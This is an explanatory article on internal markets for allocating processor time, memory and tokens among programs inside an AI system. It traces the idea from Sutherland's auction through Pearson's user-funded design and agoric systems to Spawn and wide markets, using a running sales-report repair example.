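# Internal markets for dividing computing power among an AI's programs, with a person supplying the feedback

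## The problem: dividing computing power among an AI's own programs

An internal market divides computing power among the many programs inside a single AI system. A program can be a rule, a piece of code or a language model with its own instructions. Each program holds some money, which it spends on processor time, memory or the right to take the next step in a task. It earns money when its work proves useful to another program or to the person the system serves. The main alternative is a central scheduler (also called an orchestrator), a single controller that assigns the work and the computing power.

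A company might run a software assistant on its own server. A user writes that the nightly sales report has stopped arriving and asks the assistant to fix it. The assistant has five programs that can help. A planner breaks the job into steps, a searcher reads log files and documentation, a coder writes changes, and a tester runs them. A memory indexer sorts what the system has stored so that later searches go faster. All five need the same processors and memory. The user has also limited the number of tokens the programs can use. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and its suppliers bill by the token.

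At every moment, something has to decide which of the five programs run, for how long and with how much memory. The tester could spend twenty minutes on the full set of tests or one minute on a handful. The coder could make one careful attempt or three quick ones side by side, but three would leave little computing power for the tester. The indexer doesn't help with tonight's repair, but if it never runs, every later search will be slower. The assistant also has to stop at some point, because the repair may not be worth another hour of computing.

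There is also a choice of method, because computing capital and tokens can substitute for each other (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Token Economics for LLM Agents*). A small model that reasons at length may reach the same answer as a large one that replies at once. Token use has grown quickly, since a program that plans, uses a tool, reads the result and plans again consumes tokens on every pass. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, weekly traffic rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. Programs that work together also use tokens to coordinate by keeping one another informed, on top of the tokens they use for the task itself.

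### Why the choice is itself expensive

A scheduler that examined every option before each step would use up much of the computing power it was supposed to save. A user posting as whpearson (presumably Will Pearson, who has proposed an internal market) called this the "resource allocation problem" in *Open Thread, September 2010* (2010), on the web forum LessWrong. He wrote that producing any piece of knowledge takes resources that could have gone elsewhere, so asking how we know something also raises the question of why we spent resources finding it out. The same problem arises in organisations and computer systems, and it is awkward because "making a decision about how to allocate resources takes resources itself".

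Pearson concluded that a formal optimum was "seemingly impossible" and proposed a more modest aim: systems that can shift resources between their activities with as little overhead as possible. The comment offers no proof of the impossibility, and in simple cases an optimum does exist. Suppose a scheduler on one processor takes *c* processor-seconds each time it runs. Suppose also that its decisions go stale at a steady rate, so that *s* seconds after a decision a fraction *a* × *s* of the processor's work is going to the wrong program. If the scheduler runs every *T* seconds, the average share of the processor lost is

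*c*/*T* + *aT*/2

The first term is the loss from deciding, and the second is the loss from acting on old decisions. Their sum is smallest when *T* = √(2*c*/*a*). With *c* at 0.02 processor-seconds and *a* at 0.01 per second, the best interval is two seconds and the loss is 2 per cent. Running the same scheduler ten times a second would lose about 20 per cent, nearly all of it to scheduling. For a language model that deliberated for eight seconds over each decision, the best interval would be 40 seconds, and the loss would still be 40 per cent unless its decisions went out of date more slowly.

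A commenter replying to Pearson recalled reading about a similar case, in which a program shared out work in a large server farm so that idle machines could be switched off. The program ran many times a second and used more power than it saved, and the fix was to run it less often. The commenter advised making bigger decisions less often. He was working from memory and warned of possible errors, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence.

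The calculation above takes *a* as known, but measuring how fast decisions go stale also uses computing power, and so does deciding how carefully to measure it. In practice a designer ends this regress by fixing some rule by hand and accepting that it will sometimes be wrong.

An internal market is one such rule, and it uses computing power itself. No single program needs to compare every option. The coder estimates only what the next step is worth to the coder, and the auction compares the bids. But if ten language models each read a 5,000-token description of the task before bidding, the auction uses 50,000 tokens before any work begins. Recent experiments avoid most of that computation. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), a market among prompted language models, each model carries a fixed bid. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), a lightweight neural network sets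 the bids of each agent (a language model that acts on the task). Bids that take less computation can be less accurate, though, and how much accuracy a market can give up is an open design question.

### Two things a market can allocate

The word "market" covers two quite different arrangements in this literature.

One of them sells machine resources such as processor time, memory and tokens. Ivan Sutherland's *A futures market in computer time* (1968) describes an early example, in which people sharing one computer bid for time on it. The price moved with demand, and the operators could control the relative priority of users so that more important projects got better access. Sutherland listed another advantage over monthly schemes, which tended to produce regular swings in use. The likely reason is that people save up a monthly allowance and then rush to spend it, while a price that moves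 with demand gives them a reason to shift their work to quiet hours.

In *Tycoon*, a later system for sharing networked computers, a bid names a machine, a type of resource, a number of credits and a length of time. The auctioneer on each machine divides each bidder's credits by the time to get a rate of spending, then shares out the resource in proportion to those rates. Suppose the tester bids two credits a second for a processor while the coder and the indexer bid one each. The tester gets half of the processor, the others get a quarter each, and the whole processor costs four credits a second. If the planner then bids four credits a second, the price doubles to eight and the tester's share falls to a quarter. The tester can accept the smaller share, raise its bid or wait, and all four programs keep running in the meantime.

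In the other arrangement, programs bid to buy the task in its current state, and only the winner may carry out the next step. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, each agent buys the task from the previous agent, transforms it and sells it to the next. In the assistant's case, the searcher might find the log line that explains the failure, then sell the task, with that finding attached, to the coder.

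Selling a turn differs from selling processor time. If the coder wins the turn, it works on the repair next, but the sale does not determine how many processors it may use or whether the indexer can keep running in the background. The buyer of a turn pays the program that acted before it, whereas the buyer of processor time pays whoever owns the machine. A turn also goes whole to one winner, while bidders can split a processor in any proportion.

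Running costs can still influence a market for turns. The agents in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* have similar abilities but different costs, and each must recover its costs from the price at which it sells the task on. An agent with lower costs can therefore bid more for the same step. But the auction still sells the task, and it does not involve fitting several programs into limited memory.

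Most experiments with internal markets have tested only the sale of turns. A good result usually means that the market chose well between programs like the coder and the searcher, which is weak evidence that it would also divide the server's processors and memory sensibly.

### The basic terms

The terms come from economics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. The numbers can come from the repair job.

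A *state* is everything that describes the task at a given moment, including the files, the error message and the searcher's notes. A *reward* is a number that measures how good a result was. In an internal market, the reward is usually money from the payer, the person (or a stand-in for the person) whose payments bring money into the system. For example, the user might pay 100 credits for a working repair and nothing for a failure.

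The *value* of a state *s* is V(*s*) = E[reward | *s*], the average reward over all the ways the task might continue from *s*. If the assistant succeeds in three in ten such jobs when it has only the user's complaint to go on, the first state is worth 30 credits. Once the searcher has found the cause, the chance of success might be 80 per cent, which makes the state worth 80. The coder's change might raise the value to 95. When the tests pass and the user pays, it reaches 100.

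*Credit assignment* means working out how much each earlier step contributed to a result. The user's 100 credits arrive just after the tester acts, although the tester did little. A natural measure of each step is the change in value it caused, which is 50 for the searcher, 15 for the coder and 5 for the tester. These add up to 70, the whole rise from 30 to 100. This measure mixes skill with luck, since the value would have fallen if the same test had failed. It also requires knowing the values, which the programs aren't given. A market in turns is meant to reveal them through prices. If the coder pays 80 credits for a task that the searcher bought for 30, the searcher earns 50, and no one has to calculate its contribution.

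A *bid* is an offer to pay a stated amount for a resource or a turn. An *auction* is the rule that turns a set of bids into an allocation and a set of payments, and a *price* is what a buyer actually pays. Under some rules, the winner pays less than it bid. There is some disagreement over how much of this a system needs to count as a market. *MarketBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents perform as market participants, does not count "strategy auctions", a method that scores the plans of several models and sends the work to one of them, because the bids do not come from agents pricing their own chances of success and costs. *Economy of Minds* would be a borderline case by that standard, because its bids are fixed and the surviving bids move towards the true value only as programs that overbid are removed.

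A program's *wealth* is the money it holds, which limits what it can bid. Wealth is a rough record of past usefulness, because a program that repeatedly pays more for turns than it earns from them runs out of money and can no longer compete. A useful new program can also be unable to compete because it has had no chance to earn.

According to He and colleagues, tokens are a factor of production, a medium of exchange and a unit of account, which makes sense when companies bill by the token. Inside a system, it helps to distinguish tokens from credits, which serve as money. Using a token consumes it and the processor time behind it, whereas spending a credit moves it to another program's account, where it can be spent again.

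### Where the idea comes from

CommerceNet, an electronic-commerce consortium, cites a University of Florida survey that traces the market approach to computing back to Sutherland's auction, in which the bidders were people. Programs became the bidders in the 1980s, when John Holland built learning systems in which simple rules bid against one another for the right to post a message. In 1988 Mark S. Miller and K. Eric Drexler, in the essays *Markets and Computation* and *Incentive Engineering*, set out a design for "agoric" systems (from the Greek *agora*, a marketplace) in which programs would pay for storage and processor time. Michael Wellman's market-oriented programming, introduced in 1993, computed allocations from the prices at which supply and demand balance. *MarketBench* notes that this method works when the agents can price their own costs and constraints accurately. Later in the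 1990s Eric Baum built economies of programs, among them the Hayek machine, which used Holland's idea with stricter rules about money. The idea returned in 2025 and 2026 with language models, which make it easy to produce many specialists, since changing the instructions is enough to turn a planner into a tester. According to *MarketBench*, commercial coding agents mostly rely instead on central software that routes subtasks, manages the use of tools and decides when to try again.

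## Will Pearson's proposal: programs own resources and the user supplies the money

Will Pearson has proposed a computer in which programs own the memory and processing power they use and trade them in a market with money that the user supplies. He developed the idea between 2001 and 2024 in a dissertation, an open-source project and a series of posts. Early on he built and tested a system in which programs own memory and compete for it. But in his posts he doesn't give rules for the market or report a test with a person paying.

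### Programs that own memory

*No Fixed Bias* (Pearson 2001) describes a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. Each cell of the machine's memory has one owner, which controls what other programs may do with the contents. The programs copy themselves into new memory and alter the copies, so better programs can appear over time. The title page is dated 2001, but the text cites work from 2002. The paper gives the author's name as William Pearson, who is very likely the Will Pearson of the later posts, because the designs have so much in common.

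Energy takes the place of money. A program spends it to carry out instructions and can also spend it to take over another program's memory. A program with 500 units can overwrite one with 300 by spending 300. If it has only 200 units, the attempt fails and both programs lose one unit. Pearson compared this to the way companies use money, with the programmer as both consumer and government.

In the tests, a program received as much energy as the number it left in its output cell. The first program started at 100, and the maximum was 131,069. In five of the ten runs the average settled at about 65,000, which puzzled Pearson until he examined two of the programs. Both had begun to output their own memory address, which is in effect a random number between zero and the maximum. Both had also stopped altering their copies, so the population couldn't improve further. When he let the programs alter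 only the output number in their copies, the average reached 120,724.

He also tried letting programs overwrite weaker ones for free. Programs did significantly better, probably because the best ones spread faster. But Pearson warned that this could stifle innovation on other tasks, and the test had only one measure of success. Free overwriting could badly damage a system whose programs do different jobs. For example, the software assistant's coder could erase the memory indexer after doing well for one night.

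The programs did not trade in these tests. The machine replaced each program's energy with a new amount at every evaluation, so programs had little reason to save it or pay one another. Pearson did describe such payments in a thought experiment about a child learning to read. The child sees the letter N and says its name, and the teacher says "Well done Johnny". The praise goes to the part of the mind that controls speech, which pays a share to the part that recognised the N. That part then pays the part that created it.

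Pearson wanted a program to be free to pay whichever others had helped it, unlike a rule in Holland's systems, which always pays the one before it. He expected programs that kept the whole reward to become known as bad debtors and lose the help of the others, so he concluded that there would be no free riders. But the freedom to pay the right helpers isn't a reason to pay them. A bad reputation deters free riding only if the helpers can tell which programs failed to pay them and can refuse to help next time.

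By July 2003 the virtual machine had become part of Codesoup, an open-source project. In its manifesto, Pearson complained that computers do what programmers guess their users want, plus whatever the programmers want for themselves. He hoped for programs that would change themselves to suit the user. One danger was that they might stop following the user's wishes as they changed. He proposed that the user reward the programs she liked with energy, which would help them overwrite the others.

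So a human judge was part of his plan four years before the better-known message of 2007. The judge seems to have been only planned, since an easy way to interact with the user was still among the project's goals, and the energy came from a fitness function outside the programs. The software, Codesoup, did exist, and its user guide gives the commands for running a program and saving statistics about the program's performance.

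### A currency that programs pass on

Pearson (2007) took up the idea again in a message to a mailing list on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He wanted experimental code to be able to replace older code without damaging the system. On an ordinary computer, faulty code can damage everything around it. Running it in a sandbox (a sealed-off area) prevents this, but then it can't replace anything outside. A system could require a formal proof before accepting a change, but that would rule out guesses and suggestions that no one can prove in advance.

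His alternative was to build a measure of each program's worth into the computer. A fixed function detects obviously good and bad situations, such as finding food or suffering an injury. Every so often it gives value to the programs that control the system's outputs. These pass some of it to the programs that supplied them with information, which do the same in turn. Each program has its own rule of thumb for dividing what it receives, and this rule can change along with the rest of its code.

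In the software assistant, the fixed function might check whether the sales report has arrived and give the coder 100 units for the repair. The coder keeps 40 and passes 60 to the searcher, which found the cause. The searcher keeps 40 and passes 20 to the indexer, which made the search faster. The total is still 100 because of credit conservation, the rule that programs can pass money on but cannot create it.

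The exception is overwriting, in which a program that has proved itself replaces another. The system then removes an amount of money that depends on how useful the replaced program was. If the coder overwrites the indexer and pays 20 units, the total falls from 100 to 80. Pearson didn't explain what happens to the indexer's own 20 units. If they vanish too, only 60 remain. Setting the right price also requires measuring usefulness well. The indexer mostly helps with later searches, so the price of overwriting it tonight may be too low.

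Unlike in the dissertation, value lasts and moves between programs, so a program that never directly controls an output can still earn enough to keep running. However, the judge is again a fixed function. Pearson pointed to addiction and the brain's dopamine system as signs that the brain works similarly. These are only analogies. Dopamine may help signal which actions turned out well, but he offered no evidence that parts of the brain hold a limited stock of value and pay each other with it.

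### The user as the source of money

Pearson (2010) combined a market with a human payer in *The Computer Admin problem*, a post to an online group about future computers. He observed that the average person "doesn't make a good computer administrator" and defined the job he wanted the computer to do for itself. A computer has resources, such as memory and processing power, and each resource belongs exclusively to one program. The system has to find and maintain an assignment of resources to programs that keeps the user satisfied.

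Pearson thought an exact solution was out of reach, since there are infinitely many possible programs and a large random search would make the computer unusable while it ran. He proposed a free market, one of the most flexible ways he knew of assigning resources, with the user "acting as the money source". He credited earlier work on markets by Eric Baum and by Miller and Drexler, whose design in *Markets and Computation* already made the ultimate user pay for computing. He wanted to explore a version that began with pre-written programs that had "a decent idea of what they are doing".

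Pearson's own experiments give a reason to start with competent programs. The programs in his dissertation altered their copies almost blindly, and many got stuck after finding one easy improvement. Random changes would work even worse for finding a program that can repair a sales report. But if a market begins with good programs, some of its success comes from the people who wrote them, so a fair test would have to compare it with the same programs under a central scheduler.

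Replacing the fixed function with a person changes what the system can learn to do, because a fixed function can reward only the situations its author thought of in advance. A user can reward a tidy report or a quiet evening without defining either. But she has limited time and sees mostly finished results, so deciding when and how much to pay is a problem too.

Programs would also gain resources differently, by buying them from other programs. In the 2007 design, a strong program overwrites a weaker one, which cannot prevent this. In an ordinary market, the owner can refuse to sell, and it receives the money if it does sell. The indexer could sell some memory while the coder is busy, then use the proceeds to buy it back overnight.

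### Protecting ownership without an administrator

Pearson wanted to protect ownership with capability-based security, since owning memory means little if any other program can overwrite it. A capability is a reference to a resource that also carries the right to use it, and programs cannot forge one. A program without a capability for a file cannot open that file, no matter who started the program.

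Most operating systems instead run a program with all of its user's permissions. *Spritely Core* gives the example of Alisha, who starts a game of Solitaire. The game could read her love letters, upload her banking information, or lock her files and demand a ransom. In a capability system, it could use only what someone had given it, perhaps a window to draw in and a file for the scores.

Capabilities fit a market well because a program can sell a resource by handing over the capability for it. If the coder buys some of the indexer's memory, it receives the capability for that memory. However, a program can usually pass on a copy of a capability and keep the original, which Pearson didn't discuss. To make ownership exclusive, the system therefore has to cancel the seller's copy as part of the sale. His earlier virtual machine avoided this problem by recording a single owner for every cell.

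Pearson also overstated the weakness of existing systems when he wrote that sharing memory for reading also lets the other program write to it. Common operating systems can share memory read-only. But they still give programs far more access than they need, which is the better argument for capabilities.

In *Initial question*, from a later thread in the same group, Pearson (2010) explained why he wanted this kind of protection. He was concerned that computers might run hostile code, and he didn't want the capture of any one component to bring down the whole system. That meant doing without "Ring 0", the processor's most privileged mode, in which the core of the operating system runs.

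J. Andrew Rogers, another member of the group, liked capabilities but doubted that anyone could decentralise authority completely. He argued from game theory that such a system works only if the participants follow particular strategies, and that even small departures can lead to bad results or to a system that is centralised in practice. The known solutions, he said, are all variants of pricing each transaction at its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), and they work reasonably well only in simple systems. He had met the problem in projects where governments wanted to pool resources but didn't trust one another, and every scheme turned out to have a hidden central authority.

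Rogers gave no proof, and governments are a harder case than programs on one computer. Pearson replied that he wasn't thinking of anything very distributed. But even on one computer, something has to record which program owns what and how much money each one holds. Hostile code that gained control of this record could assign itself all the money and resources. A market can spread out the decisions about which programs get which resources, but it still needs a small trusted core to enforce the results.

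### The missing market rules

Pearson promised more detail in later posts, but the discussion that followed in *Initial question* was about processors and security. He left open how programs would set a price. If the coder and the tester both want the indexer's memory, they could bid in an auction, pay a posted price or bargain with the indexer, and each method would reward different behaviour.

He also did not say how much the user pays or how money leaves the system. In the 2007 design, overwriting removes some money, but he mentioned no such mechanism in 2010. If the user adds 100 credits for every repair and programs only pay each other, the total grows by 100 each time. Prices would tend to rise, and a program's savings would buy less over time. One way to prevent this would be to charge programs for processor time and take that money out of circulation.

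The 2010 post also doesn't explain where a new program would get its first money, though Pearson had been willing in 2007 to accept changes from any source, including random guesses. The money might be a gift, a loan or a share of the parent program's wealth.

### Self-managing AI

In 2024, Pearson applied the idea of self-managing systems to AI in *Will Pearson's Shortform*, his brief notes on LessWrong. He thought AI systems might become too complex to manage by hand once the field moves beyond large language models. A self-managing system could decide how much computing power each AI subprocess gets and adjust the shares in real time as the problems change. It could also decide when to train on new data.

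Pearson's note offers a use for the 2010 design but doesn't fill in its rules, since it mentions neither a market nor a payer. Training would be a hard test for such a market because it takes processors away from tonight's work in return for better answers later. Some program would have to buy the processor time now and wait for the benefit, and the program that can predict the benefit may not have the money.

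The note repeats his objection to an all-powerful administrator. Modern computers rely on a "super user", an account that can override all the others, and Pearson expected that replacing it would take a great deal of engineering. He also doubted that large companies would do the work, because self-managing systems would make it easier for people to run their own AI and so weaken the hold of the companies that sell AI through the cloud. He expected the companies either not to build such systems or to keep them private, as they do with their cloud infrastructure. He thought a hardware maker might still find it profitable to build them.

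This is a prediction about incentives, and the comparison with cloud infrastructure is only partly right. Kubernetes assigns programs to machines across a data centre, and Google released it as open-source software in 2014. Anyone can run it on their own computers, and Google still sells computing power to people who don't want to.

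## Pricing processor time, memory and other resources

Pearson did not specify how programs would set prices, but detailed rules already existed. In the agoric systems described in *Markets and Computation*, every resource has an owner who charges for its use. Each program that pays for processor time passes the cost on to whoever requested its work, perhaps adding a royalty for its author, until the charge reaches the user.

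Suppose a second of processor time in the software assistant costs two credits. The searcher works for ten seconds, pays the processor's owner 20 credits and charges the planner 23, which includes a royalty of three. The coder works for 15 seconds and charges the planner 30. The planner bills the user 53 credits, plus its own costs. If the repair isn't worth that much to the user, she can set a lower limit, and the work stops when spending reaches it.

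### What the market needs underneath

Like Pearson's 2010 design, an agoric system protects ownership with capabilities. A program also needs a capability to contact another program. It can get one from its creator, receive one in a message or hold one because it created the other program. No program can read or alter another's contents without consent, so the coder can't copy the searcher's notes without paying.

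Each program must also pay for the resources it uses, which ordinary systems rarely require. Round-robin, a common scheduler, gives every running program an equal turn, so with five programs each gets 20 per cent of the processor. If the coder splits into six copies, the copies together get 60 per cent and the other four programs drop to 10 per cent each. In a market, the six copies would have to share the coder's money, so splitting wouldn't bring it any extra processor time.

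### Auctioning the processor

In *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, Drexler and Miller (1988) designed an auction that sells processor time in short slices. A program with urgent work bids more. But a waiting program isn't running, so it can't respond when others outbid it, a problem they compared to auctioning "wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd".

Their solution is for each program to leave instructions with the auctioneer before it stops running. The instructions contain an opening bid, a rate at which the bid rises and access to an account that will pay. After waiting for *t* slices, a program with opening bid *b* and rate *r* has a bid of

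*b* + *r* × *t*

At the start of each time slice, the auctioneer runs the program with the highest bid and charges it the second-highest bid. Since a program's own bid doesn't set the price it pays, it gains nothing by estimating its rivals' bids and bidding just above them, so it can bid what the slice is worth to it.

Suppose the coder bids eight credits for every slice and the tester bids five. The indexer opens at one credit and raises its bid by two for each slice it waits. After running, a program returns to its opening bid.

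| Slice | Coder's bid | Tester's bid | Indexer's bid | Winner | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 1 | Coder | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 | Coder | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 5 | Coder | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 7 | Coder | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 9 | Indexer | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 5 | 1 | Coder | 5 |

The indexer runs in every fifth slice, although its work is the least urgent. The tester never runs while the coder keeps bidding eight, because the tester can't change its bid without running.

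Even with a rising bid, a program could wait forever if newcomers could open with ever higher bids. The auctioneer therefore also limits the opening bid. If the limit is ten, the indexer's bid passes it after five slices of waiting. After that, if the indexer's bid rises at the fastest rate the auctioneer allows, only programs that already have higher bids can go first. The number of those programs is finite, so the indexer eventually gets its turn.

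This protects a program with unimportant work only while it has enough money. If the indexer's account can't cover its bid, the auctioneer replaces the bid with a fixed one equal to the remaining balance. With four credits left, the indexer would wait behind both the coder and the tester until the price fell. It might do well at night, when the other programs are idle and slices cost almost nothing. But if the server is always busy, someone has to give the indexer more money or accept that the index will go out of date.

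The rate also determines roughly how much of the processor a program gets. If the price of a slice is steady at *P* and a program's bid always starts at zero, its share is about *r*/*P*, so a rate of two and a price of eight give it about a quarter. If every program opens at zero and uses the same rate, the auction becomes an ordinary round-robin scheduler. Drexler and Miller recommended these settings as the default so that programmers who didn't care about prices could ignore them.

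A lottery can also keep low bidders from waiting forever. Eggleston, Jamin and colleagues, in *Survivability through Market-Based Adaptivity*, studied lotteries for sending packets of data across a network. The chance that a packet goes next equals its bid divided by the sum of all the bids. For the first slice in the table, this rule would give the indexer one chance in 14, and the tester would get slices too. But an urgent program can lose to a trivial one by bad luck.

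Programs also need a way to pay for each other's work. In *Incentive Engineering*, each request carries access to an expense account. When the planner asks the searcher to read the logs, the searcher pays for its slices from the planner's account. The planner can limit what the searcher can spend by opening a separate account with, say, 30 credits in it, but it could lose all 30 if the searcher runs out just before finding the cause.

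### Rent for memory

Processor time is lost if no one uses it, whereas a program can occupy memory indefinitely. Drexler and Miller therefore proposed that programs rent memory. The landlord accepts bids from highest to lowest until one doesn't fit in the remaining space, and the price offered in that bid becomes the rent for everyone. No single request can exceed about 1 per cent of the memory, so at least 99 per cent of it is in use when demand is high.

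Programs pay rent in advance. If a program can't pay, the landlord evicts it, which may mean deleting it or moving it to cheaper storage such as a disk. This does the job of garbage collection, which finds and clears data that no program needs any more. A program that others use can pay its rent from the fees it charges them, but an abandoned one runs out of money.

Rent also solves a problem that is hard to solve with ordinary garbage collection. Suppose three programs on three companies' computers refer to one another, but nothing else refers to any of them. Each looks useful on its own computer because another program refers to it. Moving them onto one machine would reveal that they are useless, but the companies may not trust one another enough to move them. With rent, the three programs can pass money among themselves, but they earn none from outside, so rent eventually uses up their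 money.

The assistant might have a useful program that is rarely needed, such as one that restores files from a backup. The programs that might need it pay a retainer to keep it in memory, but each gains if the others pay instead. A program could also avoid the fee by reaching the backup program through a middleman. Drexler and Miller suggested turning the retainer into an investment. Any program that uses the backup program pays a surcharge, which is divided among the programs that paid retainers, in proportion to what they paid.

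If the backup program still can't pay its rent, it sends an alert to its clients. They pay if they can. Otherwise they pass the alert on to their own clients, and so on until it reaches a program with enough money. The landlord may evict the backup program before that happens. The code for the alerts was published without having been run.

This bookkeeping takes far more computation than ordinary garbage collection, so it makes sense only for large, long-lived programs. Charging at random reduces the work. For example, the system can bill a small program 100 credits for one slice in every 100, chosen at random, instead of one credit for every slice. The average charge is the same, and most slices need no accounting.

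### When the user owns the machine

In the assistant's case, the same user may own the server, the programs and the money. She might pay 100 credits for the repair, and the programs might spend 60 of them on processor time and memory. Those 60 credits return to her because she owns the server. She loses no money by using the market, though running it takes some computing power.

This also suggests an answer to Pearson's problem of a growing money supply. If the user pays for repairs only with the rent she has collected, the total amount of money stays the same. The relative size of her payments, such as how much she pays for a repair compared with a tidy report, matters far more than their absolute size, because doubling them all would eventually just double the prices.

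Once the money only circulates, the market's sole product is information. *Markets and Computation* gives the example of deciding whether to keep a result or work it out again when someone needs it. A program should keep the result if

cost of storing it < number of requests × cost of recomputing it

where both sides cover the same period. Suppose the indexer holds a summary of the logs that costs three credits an hour to store. The searcher asks for it twice an hour, and recomputing it costs two credits each time. Recomputing would cost four credits an hour, so the indexer should keep the summary. If the rent rises to five credits, it should delete it. If the price of processor time then doubles, recomputing costs eight credits and keeping the summary is worthwhile again. The indexer can make all these decisions without knowing why the prices changed.

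Prices can also allocate machines better than a list of priorities. *Markets and Computation* describes two tasks that both run better on the faster of two machines. Suppose the more important task is worth ten credits on the fast machine and nine on the slow one, while the other is worth eight on the fast machine and only one on the slow one. A priority scheduler gives the fast machine to the important task, for a total value of 11. In a market, the slow machine would cost less because only the important task has much use for it. If the fast machine cost four credits and the slow one cost one, the important task would choose the slow machine and the other task would choose the fast one, for a total value of 17.

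This information may not be worth the overhead of collecting it. One proposal, which Miller and Drexler credit to Terry Stanley, is to turn the market off during busy periods and record only basic statistics. At night, when processor time is cheap, the system would replay the day's work with full accounting and daytime prices, then use the results to make better choices the next day.

If the programs use language models from an outside supplier, the user pays real money for every token. Internal credits then need a fixed exchange rate with real money. Otherwise, the coder might buy expensive tokens with credits that cost the user nothing.

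### Which resource markets people built

Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) built *Spawn*, a working market for processor time on a network of workstations. Each idle machine auctioned its time in slices. The winner of a slice had the machine to itself, paid the second-highest bid, and could continue into the next slice if it could afford the current price. If it couldn't, the system terminated it, and it couldn't move to another machine.

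Users supplied the money, and administrators set their incomes. A program could start subtasks and divide its money among them, but it couldn't create money. A large job spread to more machines when prices were low and shrank to fewer when prices rose.

In tests on up to nine machines, Spawn itself used about 10 per cent of the computing power with one-minute slices and 7.6 per cent with two-minute slices. These figures fit a fixed overhead of about three seconds per slice plus a continuous overhead of about 5 per cent. Waldspurger and colleagues attributed most of the overhead to detailed logging and a shared file server, so a more polished version might have used less. Even so, Spawn's slices had to be far longer than the milliseconds for which an ordinary operating system runs a program at a time.

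When several jobs competed in Spawn, each got a share of the processor time close to its share of the money. But the jobs were simulations made of many independent trials, which are unusually easy to divide. In the sales-report repair, the tester can't start until the coder has finished, so extra machines may be worth little. Spawn also had no protection against a malicious user forging money.

Harty and Cheriton (1992) developed a market for memory in an experimental operating system, which they describe in *Application-Controlled Physical Memory using External Page-Cache Management*. Each program receives a regular income in a currency called drams and pays for every megabyte it holds, by the second. If a program earns one dram a second and a megabyte costs 0.1 drams a second, it can hold ten megabytes permanently, or save for nine minutes and then use 100 megabytes for one minute. The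 system takes memory back from programs that run out of drams. It also taxes savings, so that programs can't all save up and then demand more memory than exists.

Harty and Cheriton said that the results so far suggested a stable and efficient market, but the measurements in their paper concern other parts of the memory system. One of them shows why it helps a program to know how much memory it can use. In a simulated database, queries took an average of 43 milliseconds when an index fitted in memory and 575 when the system kept moving parts of it to and from disk. When the program instead deleted the index and rebuilt it as needed, the average was 55 milliseconds. No one paid for memory in this test, so it supports letting programs choose how to use their memory but doesn't show that prices are the best way to guide that choice.

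Eggleston and colleagues tested their method only in simulation, by replaying requests that real web caches had received. A cache stores copies of popular pages, and theirs kept the pages with the highest number of requests multiplied by value per byte. A cache would make the same choices if websites paid it for each page it served. In one trial, the method delivered more value than the usual rules, which consider only how often or how recently people have requested a page. But websites could gain by exaggerating the value of their pages, so the method would need an auction or some other incentive for them to be truthful.

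*Resource Market*, a plan from the open-source project Muq, was never built. Existing and proposed uses of a computer would bid against each other in a currency based on processor cycles. The system could then decide, for example, whether to delete a rarely used library to make room for cached web pages. It would always put spare capacity to use, for example by fetching pages the owner was likely to want next. The plan ends with a request for someone to build a prototype.

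Tycoon was another working system, but it shared computers between people's jobs, much as Spawn did. Lai (2005) observed in *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* that few economic proposals for sharing computers ever went into operation. Miller and Drexler thought agoric systems hadn't appeared because programmers had no urgent need for them and small systems didn't justify the accounting.

### Trading many goods at once

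The processor auction and the memory market each sell one resource, but a program often needs several together. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) propose a "wide market" that trades many goods at once. The goods can include computing resources and the programs' own products, such as the searcher's notes. A program buys only what it needs, so it doesn't have to value the entire task. Several programs can also work at the same time, each on the goods it owns.

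The market repeats four steps:

1. Each program states how much it would pay for any bundle of goods. The market caps this at the program's wealth, so a program with 20 credits can't bid more than 20 for anything.
2. The market finds a price for each good and divides the goods among the programs.
3. Programs pay for the goods they now hold and receive money for the goods they held before.
4. Each program uses its goods to make new ones and collects any reward, and the next round begins.

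The prices in the second step must be equilibrium prices, meaning that the market allocates every unit, no program pays more than its bid, and each program gets the bundle with the greatest difference between its bid and the price. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume that some procedure can find these prices, though they note that computing them is often intractable.

A simple way to set prices is to raise the price of any good in short supply and lower the price of any good left over. Economists call this *tâtonnement*, French for groping. If programs request 130 seconds of processor time and only 100 are available, the price rises, and it keeps adjusting until demand matches supply.

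This works when goods are gross substitutes, meaning that raising the prices of some never reduces demand for the others (*Auction Algorithms for Market Equilibrium with Weak Gross Substitute Demands*, 2019). Economists proved that continuous price adjustment then converges to an equilibrium. Under a slightly stricter condition, in which demand for the other goods must rise, the equilibrium is also unique, according to *Tâtonnement in Homothetic Fisher Markets* (2023).

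Processor time and memory sometimes meet the condition that raising the price of one resource doesn't reduce demand for another. When memory becomes expensive, the indexer deletes its summary and recomputes it, so it uses more processor time. But the tester might need both a processor and a block of memory to run, so that the pair is worth 15 credits to it and either one alone is worth nothing. At six credits each, it buys both. If the price of memory then rises to ten, it buys neither, so demand for the processor falls although its price hasn't changed.

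In such cases there may be no equilibrium prices. Suppose the indexer can use either the processor or the memory, and having at least one is worth ten credits to it. For the tester to get both, each must cost at least ten, or the indexer would buy one. But then the pair costs at least 20, which is more than the tester will pay. If the indexer gets one instead, no one has any use for the other, so its price falls to zero. The indexer would then switch to the free one, unless both were free, in which case the tester would buy both. Prices could therefore keep changing forever.

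The wealth cap can cause the same trouble when goods come in whole units. Say the coder has 20 credits and can use three blocks of memory, two small ones worth 10 credits each and a large one worth 20. Its bid for any combination can't exceed 20. If the small blocks cost 4 each and the large one costs 9, the coder buys the two small ones and gains 12. If the price of one small block rises to 6, the pair would gain it only 10, so it buys the large block instead for a gain of 11 and drops the other small block, even though that block still costs 4. Without the cap, it would have bought all three blocks both times.

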